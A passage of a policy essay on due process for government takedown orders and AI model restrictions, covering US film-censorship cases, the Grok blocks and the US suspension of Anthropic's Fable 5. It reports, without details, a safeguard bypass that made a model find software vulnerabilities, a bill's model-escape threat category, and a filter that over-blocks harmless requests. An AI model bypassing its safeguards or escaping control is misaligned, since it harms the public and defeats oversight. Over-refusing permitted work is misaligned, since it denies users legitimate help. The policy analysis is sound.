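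Speech gets more protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the owner of a Baltimore cinema had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the film would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and must either license it or go to court within a short, fixed period. A judge must then rule promptly. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court held that 50 to 57 days of administrative process before a case reached a judge was too long.

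Maryland's highest court had overturned the film censors' decision in every reported case, but one of those appeals took six months. Cinema owners seldom challenged the censors, because no single film was worth a long lawsuit and distributors could show the film in most other states. A platform is in a similar position when one country demands the removal of one post.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) weakens the argument that *Freedman*, which is about permission to publish, does not apply to takedown orders because they come after publication. The books in *Bantam Books* were already on sale. A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor at least 35 notices listing books and magazines that it considered unsuitable for people under 18. In the notices, the commission thanked him for his cooperation and usually reminded him that it could recommend prosecution.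 A police officer usually visited soon afterwards, and the distributor sent the listed books back to the publishers.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Court found that the notices were "phrased virtually as orders" and held the system unconstitutional. In dissent, Justice Harlan argued that a publisher or distributor who disagreed could refuse and defend the book in court. India's government defends its notices to platforms in much the same way. The majority observed that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to sue, so the Court let the publishers sue even though the commission had apparently never written to them. The ruling still lets officials consult a distributor informally if they genuinely want to help it obey the law.

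The Court returned to pressure of this kind in a 9–0 decision on 30 May 2024 (SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered the insurance market Lloyd's lenient treatment of unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing the group's speech. The Court considered whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat, and it accepted that an offer of leniency could be one. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, a post by one of the NRA's lawyers, the Court also noted that intermediaries are often less invested in a speaker's message than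 the speaker is, and so less willing to anger a regulator.

The justices assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and sent the case back to the lower court. The NRA also knew which official to accuse, but a user who sees only "removed for legal reasons" can't allege a threat by an official they can't name.

### An advertisement, a fake nude and a joke

The balancing in *Mathews* can be roughly expressed in numbers. Suppose a share e of removal requests are wrong, and a hearing before removal would catch four-fifths of those mistakes but leave every unlawful post up for an extra day. The hearing is worthwhile if one wrongful removal does more harm than (1 − e)/(0.8e) extra days of an unlawful post. The formula ignores the cost of the hearing and assumes nobody corrects mistakes later.

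The first case is a paid advertisement in which an AI clone of a finance minister sells a trading app. If officials are wrong about 5% of such advertisements, the formula gives 24. A hearing before removal then makes sense only if removing one genuine advertisement does more harm than leaving a fraudulent one up for 24 more days, which is very unlikely. The advertiser mostly stands to lose money, so the government could compensate for a mistake, as it could have repaid Eldridge. Officials can also easily check the evidence with the minister's office. They should remove the advertisement first, tell the advertiser at once, and have someone else review any objection within a day or two.

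Suppose the error rate for intimate deepfakes is 1%. The formula gives 124, and each extra day seriously harms the woman in the image, so the case for removing the image before hearing anyone is stronger than for the advertisement. But a few requests will concern lawful material, such as an adult performer's own videos, and the person who posted it may have evidence, such as a signed contract. A counter-notice would help in those cases, and it could work without revealing who complained.

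Officials would probably be wrong much more often about satire such as the comedian's nap-tax clip, because its meaning depends on context and the minister's staff have a stake in the result. If they are wrong half the time, the formula gives 1.25, so a hearing is worthwhile if removing a lawful joke does slightly more harm than leaving a deceptive clip up for a day. Removing most jokes about politicians does that much harm, because it also discourages other comedians. A judge should therefore normally look at such a clip before anyone takes it down.

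There are exceptions, such as a realistic fake of a minister announcing a bank closure, which could cause panic within hours. Even then, a label might be enough, and an emergency order could expire within days unless a judge confirmed it.

The error rates in these examples are assumptions, but the ranking would hold even if they were quite different. Officials can also have a low overall error rate and still make frequent mistakes in a small category. If 990 of 1,000 notices concern scams and officials are wrong about 1% of them, and the other ten concern satire and officials are wrong about half, an official could truthfully call the system 98.5% accurate. India uses the same three-hour limit for all three items, so its procedure makes no allowance for the differences between them.

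If fraud and satire had separate procedures, officials would be tempted to label satire as fraud. Governments can reduce that risk with criteria that leave little room for judgement, such as whether somebody paid to promote the post, whether it asks viewers for money, or whether it shows a naked person. A judge would review any other post before it could be taken down.

### Mistakes nobody reports

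Singapore's police were asked to reconsider six of more than 70,000 website-blocking directions, or about one in 12,000. Facebook, which has to tell European users about removals, received about one complaint for every 11 posts and comments it removed. Most of the blocked sites were probably scams whose owners would never complain, but if only 1% were genuine and their owners complained as often as Facebook's users, the police would have received more than 60 requests.

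This comparison is rough, since a shop abroad may care less about losing customers in Singapore than a user cares about losing a post. Still, it suggests that the six requests reflect who received notice more than how accurate the police were.

If the poster doesn't know, only the platform can object, and the incentive formula showed how little it usually gains by doing so.

Platforms sometimes refuse takedown demands. Meta's *Case studies* describe a demand in August 2026 from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political groups and activists. The demand carried the risk of restrictions on Meta's services in the country, but Meta took no action on 77 of the pages and profiles. It temporarily restricted the other 23 in Vietnam and told the users. The ministry also wanted Threads, Meta's text-based network, to recommend less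 content about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta removed specific topics from the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam but left the posts in users' feeds and search results.

The same month, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, including some that posted political satire. Meta removed 92 under its own rules and restricted the other 91 in the country, so the request succeeded in full. Meta chose which cases to publish, so the published cases don't show how often it refuses. But they show that it can examine a government's list item by item and tell the users affected, even under threat, though in India it reportedly restricts content first.

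X refuses some Indian notices, and in August 2026 it asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an order requiring it to join the government's Sahyog portal (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)). In Australia, X rejected an informal request about Christopher Elston's post and then challenged the formal notice.

Users can't rely on a company to keep doing this, because its interests only sometimes match theirs. In October, X lost an Irish court case in which it argued that the media regulator had exceeded its powers in handling user complaints (The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026)).

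### Corrections that don't slow removal

A government could keep a three-hour deadline and still make its orders temporary. The platform would hide the post rather than delete it, and restore it after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer had confirmed the order. The burden of acting would then fall on officials instead of on the poster, who now has to act to get the post back. *Freedman* requires something similar of film censors. The Court cited as a model a New York law on obscene books, which provided a hearing within a day after both sides had stated their positions and a ruling within two days after the hearing.

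Reviewing every order in India would take only about 20 reviewers. Officials there flagged about 298,000 web addresses in five months, or nearly 2,000 a day, which at five minutes each is about 160 hours of work a day. Five minutes is several times what a platform's moderator typically gets, though still short, and the reviewers would not risk a fine. They could spend less time on obvious scams and more on political posts.

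Automatic restoration would be wrong for some content, such as a fake nude, which shouldn't reappear just because a review was late. For intimate images and paid advertisements, the takedown order could stand unless the poster objected, and the objection would start the 72 hours. This works only if the poster receives notice.

Written reasons help little if they go only to a platform that complies regardless, as it did in the Haryana case. Sending them to the poster as well would take little extra work, and the officer would know that a hostile reader might see them. If the police need secrecy, a judge could let them delay notifying the poster for a fixed period.

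Random audits can find mistakes even if nobody complains. An outside auditor could draw 400 orders at random and check each against the law. If 20 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 7%, however many orders the government had issued. At half an hour per order, the check would take one person about five weeks. The auditor should draw a separate sample of political posts, because a sample of 400 would include only about four if such posts make up 1% of orders. The government would also have to keep copies of the removed posts. Singapore's promised audits and India's monthly reviews would serve this purpose only if an outsider carried them out and published the results.

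A public register of orders would let journalists and researchers look for mistakes too. Researchers needed a leaked list to find the sites that Italy's Piracy Shield had wrongly blocked. But a register with the address of every removed item would also be a directory of scam pages and fake nudes. For those, it could show the issuing office, legal ground, date and outcome without the address. For political posts, it should include the address and, where lawful, a copy of the post.

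Penalties for false requests are harder to design. Fining people for honest mistakes would deter victims, so penalties should apply only to people who knowingly lie. Singapore's election law and American copyright law both limit penalties this way, but a stalker who signs someone else's name is hard to find. Platforms can limit this abuse by checking that the requester is the person in the image. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must also warn people who repeatedly send baseless reports, then stop processing their reports for a time.

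It would be better to penalise the office than to fine individual officials, because personal fines would probably make them reluctant to act against real fraud. A police force whose notices often failed the audit could lose the right to send them for six months, much as an EU regulator can withdraw an organisation's trusted flagger status. Its cases would go through a national unit in the meantime. This would slow some removals in that district but would give the force's senior officers a reason to read notices before signing them.

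## Template or warning for governing AI systems

A takedown order deals with one fake at a time, and the tool that made it can produce another within seconds. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines instead blocked a tool, X's chatbot Grok, because people had been using it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images.

### Three blocks on Grok

Indonesia's communications ministry acted first, blocking Grok on 10 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* identifies the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation, whose Article 9 requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Indonesia's Antara News wrote that the regulation gives the government "broad authority" to restrict platforms. The ministry also told X to explain itself, but it blocked Grok before the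 company answered.

Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, asked X and xAI for safeguards before it blocked Grok. It wrote to them on 3 and 8 January, according to TechNode Global, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported the regulator's objection that the replies relied on users to report bad images and ignored risks in the tool's design. On 11 January the MCMC had internet providers restrict Grok but not the rest of X. It later counted 17 reports and complaints about Grok, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. That is a small number for a nationwide block, though the fault was easy to confirm because the images were public.

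The Philippines blocked Grok from 16 to 21 January. In an assessment quoted by ContentAsia, its agencies cited Grok's past association with such images and the action Indonesia and Malaysia had already taken, although a neighbour's block is weak evidence that a product is dangerous.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X confirmed that it had added the required safeguards, though Bernama reported that monitoring would continue. Indonesia announced a conditional return at the end of the month. According to Marketech APAC, X had promised in writing to strengthen technical protections, restrict certain features, enforce its policies better and respond to incidents. A ministry official called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

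The blocks were incomplete, and eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* cited reports that Indonesians could still reach the chatbot through its website. X was also under pressure from governments elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much difference these three made. By 11 January it had made public image generation a paid feature, which France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, called a "scam" (Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026)).

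Still, the blocks had an advantage over takedown orders because they were meant to stop images before anyone made them. A woman whose photographs are online would not have to find and report each fake. But the blocks also shut out everyone who used Grok for something else. An order to disable the editing of photographs of real people would have addressed the same harm, and Indonesia came close to that when it accepted a promise to restrict certain features.

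### Europe's ban and its recall powers

The EU has left officials less room to choose their targets. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned apps that undress people in photographs, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Breaking one of the Act's outright bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators decided which kind of tool is unacceptable, so officials only have to decide whether a product is of that kind. That is easy for an app that advertises undressing, but will probably be harder for a general chatbot that does it on request, as Grok did.

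A similar ban would fill the gap in the Australian eSafety Commissioner's powers over "nudify" services.

The AI Act also gives regulators broader powers. If a national authority finds that an AI system is dangerous and breaks the Act, it can require the company to fix the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and other member states can object. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that refuses.

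That wording is loose, but the procedure protects companies much better than the ones available to a Taiwanese advertiser or an Indian comedian. The Act borrows it from the EU's rules on unsafe products such as toys. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to reply before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

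Laws on advanced models more often require paperwork than allow officials to stop a release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found four measures that recur in US state bills and other countries' rules, none of which is a power to suspend a model: safety frameworks, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

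The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force a model offline without such a law. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from access, whether in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

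Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk, but the government did not publish its letter or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

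The legal ground was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. For years the department had told companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Taiwan's interior ministry stretched a law in a similar way when it blocked Xiaohongshu.

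Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests.

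No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) and dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). That request was informal, so customers had no order to challenge.

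### A bill that sends the government to court

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

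Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also require the judge to settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check models. The judge would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

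Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, partly because it would make a dangerous model easier to stop. He reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch. After the June order, Anthropic had argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Under its draft, officials probably could not have imposed that order on safety grounds, because a narrow bypass that other models could match would not come close to causing $1 billion in damage.

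Anthropic says it will rewrite the draft's override of state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". But Calvin makes a good objection to a different part, because a judge who has to count only one side's losses will tend to decide for that side. Requiring the government to go to court is easier to defend, because American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other party, and the order normally expires within 14 days. If Congress let Commerce obtain one on preliminary evidence, the developer would have a judge from the start and the public would not have to wait for a full trial.

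### The case for a template

Malaysia's regulator defended its block as "a reasonable precautionary measure while the legislative and regulatory process is still ongoing". Its argument was that a law takes months or years, while a tool that strangers are using to abuse children does damage every day. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* reported that Indonesian experts also considered their government's block the right step.

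Officials can also escalate in steps, first demanding a safeguard, then restricting one feature, and blocking the whole product only if that fails. Singapore's directions to Meta on facial recognition were a milder order of this kind, and the AI Act similarly moves from repair to recall. A total block can be useful mainly as a threat that gives companies a reason to comply with milder orders.

The evidence on whether blocks are temporary is mixed. Grok was back in Malaysia after 12 days, in the Philippines after five and in Indonesia after about three weeks, and the American controls lasted 18 days. But the ministry that blocked Grok in Indonesia did not restore Reddit until July 2026, 11 years after the country blocked it (Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026)), and Taiwan extended its one-year block of Xiaohongshu indefinitely. The quick reversals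 involved products with many users and owners who negotiated. This suggests the law should set an expiry date for blocks, so that a product's return does not depend on its owner's bargaining power.

The last argument is that a regulator that handles many cases learns to recognize good evidence, and a legislature can then trust it with harder ones. Australia's experience supports this only in part. eSafety's informal requests almost stopped after a tribunal ruled against it, so the improvement came from outside correction as much as from practice. The US already has technical staff who can test models, in Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reported that CAISI tested the company's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. A government with such testers should consult them before it sends the letter.

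### The case for a warning

A broad legal ground can let a government block far more than the harm justifies. In June 2026 India blocked all of Telegram before a retest of its medical entrance examination, whose question paper had leaked (The Star, *India blocks Telegram before retest exam to curb cheating*, 2026). People who used Telegram for work or to talk to family lost access because others might cheat. Blocking a chatbot over one kind of image, as in the Grok cases, likewise cuts off its other uses.

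Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that one-off private directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. It also reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Nothing published proves this, but people could not rule it out because the government gave no public reasons and no other company was under the same order.

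Indonesia, the first country to block Grok, has also applied its powers over content to political speech. The groups SAFEnet and Remotivi had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media posts by 8 November, and attributed 94 of them to requests from the communications ministry (*Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026)). The most common subjects were criticism of the president and criticism of officials and the government, with 32 posts each, according to the Chinese version of the same article. Some of the posts blamed the president for a slow response to forest fires.

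The government denied censoring posts about the fires (Hanung, 2026, *Govt denies censoring wildfire posts on social media*). An official said the ministry could not yet identify the 94 cases and offered to open its records for comparison. The groups rely on voluntary complaints, so their figures can't show what share of all removals is political. The figures also don't show that the Grok block led to the removals, since the ministry had power over posts before the block. They do show that an office with a good case for removing fake nudes may also use its powers where its case is much weaker. In September, Indonesia's Constitutional Court required the government to give notice before it cuts access, and the ministry is preparing a system for giving that notice.

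Automated compliance hid millions of posts in India, and it takes a different form with AI models. Nobody can flag a model for deletion through a portal, but a developer that fears an order can tighten its filters. Anthropic's new filter blocked more harmless requests, which is a kind of over-removal. Fable 5 does at least notify users when it blocks a request, and it passes the question to an older model. Most of the Indian users whose posts disappeared got much less explanation.

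### How a model differs from a post

Most of these critics wrote only about models or only about posts, so applying their arguments about one to the other is an inference, and it holds up better in some cases than in others.

A developer has more means to contest an order than a comedian does. Anthropic had lawyers and access to officials, and it published a rebuttal on the day the letter arrived. Yet it complied and negotiated, and a customer brought the lawsuit. xAI's sister company X, which has fought takedown orders in India and Australia, resolved the Grok blocks by making promises. A company that needs a government's goodwill may prefer a quiet deal to a court ruling, even when its users would benefit more from the ruling. The law should therefore let customers challenge an order, as the publishers could in *Bantam Books*. It should also let courts rule on orders that have ended, so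 that officials can't avoid review by withdrawing them.

Governments would issue few orders against models. Anthropic's proposal for federal law (Anthropic, 2026) covers only companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That is probably a couple of dozen companies. India sends far too many notices to hold a hearing before each removal, but any government could hold one before each of a handful of orders. A developer also has a known address, unlike the people who posted the content in the National Stock Exchange case. The argument that harm spreads faster than courts can act is therefore much weaker for models than for posts.

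A mistaken order would also do more damage. Suppose that switching off a popular model costs its users and developer $10 million a day, or ten cents each for 100 million people. Suppose also that each day the model stays available, it has a probability p of causing $1 billion in damage, the leaked bill's threshold. Waiting a day for a judge then costs p × $1 billion on average, which is more than the cost of a day's shutdown only if p is above 1%. For a possible loss of $100 billion, p only has to be above 0.01% a day, or about 3.6% over a year.

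The $10 million figure is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Acting before a hearing makes sense for the very largest dangers, even unlikely ones, but not much for a narrow bypass of one model's safeguards.

A bypass of a model's safeguards is harder to judge than a scam advertisement, which one phone call can often settle, because it requires knowing what the model can do that freely available tools can't. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI services, so a government should adopt it only after its own experts have tested it. The first criterion alone might have changed the June decision, and a government laboratory could probably have checked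 it within a few days by giving the same task to other models.

Some evidence about AI systems is not technical. In the Grok case, anyone could see what the images were. Choosing a remedy was harder, because officials had to know whether X could disable image editing without disabling everything else.

The main difference between AI models and posts is that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned. Copies spread to private computers within hours, and a takedown order to the original site doesn't remove them. Posts have the same problem on a smaller scale. A regulator would have to act before the weights are released, so its order would resemble the film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* more than a takedown. The safeguards the Supreme Court required there, including a prompt ruling by a judge, would suit it well. Because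 a wrongly allowed release can't be undone, while a wrongful delay lasts some weeks, a short hold for testing is easier to justify for weights than for a comedian's post.

Published model weights also limit what the Grok blocks and the EU's ban can achieve. Someone who runs an image model on a home computer doesn't need an app store or chatbot to make a fake nude. The woman it shows will still have to ask the sites that host it to take it down.
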